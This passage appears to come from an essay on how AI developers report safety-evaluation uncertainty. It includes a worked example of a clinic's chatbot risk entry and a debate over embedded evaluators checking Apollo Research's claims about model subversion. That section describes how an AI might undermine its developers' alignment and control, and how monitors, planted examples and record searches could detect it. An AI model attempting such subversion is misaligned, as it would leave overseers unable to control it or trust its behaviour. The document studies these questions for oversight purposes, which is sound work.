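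Automatic collection makes this possible at scale, but it limits what the cards can show. The completeness score shows whether a developer has filled in a field, and a vague answer may count as much as a precise one. The software can flag that a benchmark has no stated limitations, but it can't identify them. Anthropic's belief that its bioweapons filters covered every platform would not have appeared as a gap, because no published record had a place to record it.

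Readers can choose between a detailed view for researchers and a summary for officials and other non-specialists. The summary explains each benchmark under three headings: what it measures, its main caveat and its intended use. Limiting the entry to one main caveat is useful because it requires a person or program to decide which caveat matters most.

Anthropic's November 2026 recommendations cover how to design, run and report safety evaluations, and draw on the company's own experience. They explain that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. A similar explanation would improve most system cards. If developers named the tests in the same sentence as the claim, readers could judge how much the comparison is worth.

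Anthropic also distinguishes between users who want something harmful and users who ask an innocent question with a high risk of unintended harm, such as what the right dose of a drug is. A clinic mostly has to worry about innocent questions, so it could learn very little from a chatbot's excellent score on a test made up of malicious requests.

| Format | What it brings out | Evidence from readers |
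|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Report Card | Severity, chance and epistemic uncertainty | None yet |
| Evaluation Cards | Missing settings and documentation, source of each score, disagreements | Favourable comments in interviews with 12 people; systematic tests planned |
| IPCC scales | Quality of evidence, agreement, probability | International study; readers misjudge the words, less so with numbers beside them |
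| GRADE | Reasons to doubt a body of evidence | Small trials; summary tables helped readers find and understand results |

None of this evidence shows that a format leads to better decisions. One person Reuel and colleagues interviewed called the time saved "huge", but an official who reads faster may still ignore the caveat.

### One entry in full

In this invented example, a clinic wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions at night. The chatbot gave no dangerous answers in 600 test conversations. The clinic expects 200,000 conversations a year, and the vendor may change the model at any time. The entry below combines ideas from several of the formats and adds three things they mostly lack: who checked each assumption, what the clinic will do as a result, and when the entry expires.

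| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In English, the chatbot gives dangerous advice in at most 0.5% of conversations. "Dangerous" means that the advice could delay emergency care or lead to a harmful dose. |
| Evidence | Nurses wrote and held 600 separate conversations in November 2026. Two other nurses read every answer and found none dangerous. |
| What the clinic did not measure, and why | Spanish, because no bilingual nurse was free; about 20,000 conversations a year will be in Spanish. Messages from real patients, because there are none yet. The error rate of the night phone line, because the clinic has never recorded it. |
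| Statistical uncertainty | The 95% upper bound is 0.5%, or 1,000 conversations a year if Spanish is as safe as English. The true number may be zero. |
| Strength of knowledge | Weak. *Data:* fair for English, none for Spanish. *Assumptions:* a strong simplification, because nurses don't write like worried patients. *Experts:* the two readers agreed. *Understanding:* poor; nobody can predict answers to new questions. |
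| Assumptions, and who checked them | Patients will get the version that the nurses tested: the IT manager compared version numbers on 30 November. The readers would recognise a dangerous answer: nobody has checked. The vendor will announce changes: nobody has checked, and the contract doesn't require it. |
| Consequence if wrong | A patient with chest pain waits until morning and dies. At the upper bound, the chatbot would give dangerous advice almost three times a day. |
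| Effect on the decision | Launch in English only. Send any message that mentions an emergency symptom to the night nurse. Keep Spanish speakers on the phone line. Have nurses read 100 randomly chosen conversations a week. |
| What would change the judgement | One confirmed dangerous answer: suspend the chatbot and investigate. 600 clean conversations in Spanish: consider launching in Spanish. |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or the day the vendor changes the model if that comes first. The medical director decides whether to renew. |

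The upper bound comes from the rule of three (3/600), and running enough tests to lower it to an acceptable level could be impractical. Suppose the medical director would accept at most 20 dangerous answers a year, or 0.01% of 200,000 conversations. The clinic would need 30,000 tests with no dangerous answers to support that rate. At ten minutes each, the nurses would need 5,000 hours to read them, and the vendor might replace the model before they finished.

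The clinic therefore sends urgent messages to a nurse, to limit the harm a bad answer can do, and keeps collecting evidence after the launch. If nurses read 100 conversations a week for a year and find nothing dangerous, the upper bound falls to about 0.06% (3/5,200), or about 100 of the 180,000 conversations in English each year. This is still five times what the director wants, but it is better evidence than the original tests because it comes from real patients' messages.

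The entry also exposes an assumption that affects the upper bound itself. Let s be the share of dangerous answers that the readers would recognise. A clean record of n tests then limits the true rate to about:

3 / (n × s)

If the readers miss one dangerous answer in five, s is 0.8 and the bound rises from 0.5% to about 0.63%, or 1,250 conversations a year. If they miss half, the bound is 1%, double the original 0.5%. The clinic could estimate s in an afternoon by mixing some known dangerous answers into the pile, but it would probably never think to do this without the line "nobody has checked".

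The missing contract term is even easier to fix. The entry expires when the vendor changes the model, but the clinic won't know about the change unless the vendor tells it. Someone could ask for the term in an email before the launch.

The entry's plan to forward emergency messages adds a new safeguard that nobody has tested. It could fail if a patient describes a heart attack as indigestion, or if a configuration error switches the forwarding off, as happened to Anthropic's filters. The safeguard needs its own line under assumptions, with a name and a date, before the chatbot goes live.

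### The same clinic with a disclaimer

The clinic could instead have written, "This chatbot uses AI and can make mistakes. Testing cannot identify every risk. Please consult a medical professional." This notice would be accurate whether the nurses had held six test conversations or 60,000, so readers could not learn from it how much the chatbot had been tested.

If the clinic's board asks in January why Spanish speakers can't use the chatbot, a manager with the full entry can answer that nobody has tested it in Spanish, and that 600 clean conversations would be enough to reconsider. The disclaimer alone would have given the manager no reason to keep Spanish speakers off the chatbot. If the vendor announces a better model in March, the full entry expires, and the medical director has to decide whether to repeat the tests. The disclaimer would still apply to the new model, so it wouldn't prompt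 that decision.

A disclaimer may reduce trust more than a numerical range does. Vague wording had that effect in van der Bles and colleagues' studies, but those studies didn't test medical advice.

Patients need a short warning, since few would want to read a ten-row table, but the clinic needs a separate record on which to base its decision. Advice to consult a professional is also of little use in the middle of the night if the clinic is using the chatbot in place of one.

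### Checking claims or publishing evidence

An outsider could check most of the clinic's entry in a day or two. It is much harder to assess the risk that a leading AI model will escape human control, and the people who would do it disagree about where to start. In September 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's.

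Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make explicit safety claims and that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Many of the principles come from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence. The claims concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors.

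Cotra thinks that verification is a valuable role for outsiders but that it is premature. In her view, companies' current claims are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. The field also has no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine its developers. She therefore thinks evaluators should work more like scientists, by forming hypotheses, finding creative ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as they can.

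She expects several benefits from publication. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately with competitors. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

Apollo's four claims are a good place to test the disagreement, because they are much more explicit than most:

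| Claim | What would disprove it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion | A training task that rewarded it | A thorough search of the training tasks |
| Strong tests suggest no tendency towards subversion | A test in which the model attempts it | Clean results from tests that the model did not recognise |
| The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally | One attempt in the company's records | A search of the records with a known miss rate |
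| The company would detect subversive reasoning | A planted example that its monitors miss | A varied set of planted examples that they catch |

One clear counterexample could refute any of these claims, so an evaluator with good access could usefully test them now. Confirming them is harder, because Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts had an unknown miss rate and evaluation awareness makes clean test results hard to interpret. Planted examples could support the last claim fairly directly, but only for reasoning that resembles the examples.

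In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 12 AI developers' public documents to see whether a reader could validate each one from the information released with it. By Chaudhury's criteria, only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. This supports Cotra's view that outsiders currently have little to verify. Apollo could reply that explicit claims are the remedy, and that an evaluator inside the company would have far more to work with than the published documents.

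Publishing everything isn't possible either. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that there will be redactions and acknowledges that METR didn't release the prompts behind one of its own investigations. Outsiders would still have to trust evaluators' honesty, but she wants them to rely as little as possible on evaluators' judgement.

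Given what is known now, Cotra has the better argument about the order of work. A verdict of "verified" on a claim that nobody knows how to confirm would give people false confidence, and they couldn't detect the mistake without seeing the evidence. But her approach needs claims too, because without them a company could publish hundreds of pages of evidence and never commit itself to anything a later discovery could contradict. Apollo also wants evaluators to report publicly, so the two positions are compatible as long as an evaluator can answer "nobody can tell yet" as well as "true" or "false".

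Both approaches depend on what evaluators can see. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators disclose their methods, their findings and the nature of their access. It also asks companies to let evaluators report disagreements with one another or with company staff. Disagreement among experts is one of the four criteria for weak knowledge, and a single agreed report can easily hide it.

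OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating the subjects of the four claims, with "scoped rules of access". If those rules exclude some records of internal use, Apollo won't be able to say that a model never attempted subversion. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, so readers will probably at least learn which records it could not examine.

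### Whether anyone will read it

An objection to recording all this is that people don't read long lists of limits. They do have trouble finding time for documents as long as Anthropic's August report. Mowshowitz, one of the most dedicated readers of these documents, mentions in *Anthropic Risk Report* the burden of having another one of that length to read every so often. All the policy specialists Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear takeaways, because officials have little time to piece together technical details.

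Position matters as well as length. Anthropic's August report argues on page 27 that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it doesn't warn until page 67 that they might have stronger ones than the company believes. A reader who stops after the argument will miss the limit that could overturn it, as NASA's managers missed the line at the bottom of the engineers' slide. The warning could be moved to page 27 without making the report longer.

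The writer should also order the limits by how much they could change the decision. For the clinic, the lack of tests in Spanish comes first because it determines who can use the chatbot. The medical director may need only one sentence: "The chatbot is safe enough to try in English, with a nurse for emergencies, but nobody has tested it in Spanish." The nurse who runs the next round of tests needs the whole entry. An open question can go in an appendix if no plausible answer would change what anyone does, but it should stay in the report because the writer may be wrong about that.

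Some parts of an entry are useful even if hardly anyone reads the rest. The clinic can put the expiry date in the medical director's calendar and set up an automatic check of the model's version number. It can also require the "who checked" field to be filled in before a launch.

A long document also doesn't need many readers to be useful. Few people will read all of Anthropic's August report, but The Next Web found the 133 million unfiltered conversations in it and reported them. Mowshowitz complains about the length, but writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports at first, because Anthropic was revealing a lot that it didn't have to.

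The objection is strongest against lists that grow with nobody responsible for them. If a developer adds a paragraph after every incident and never removes one, readers will eventually struggle to find the limits that matter. Expiry dates help with this too, since somebody has to renew each entry or delete it.
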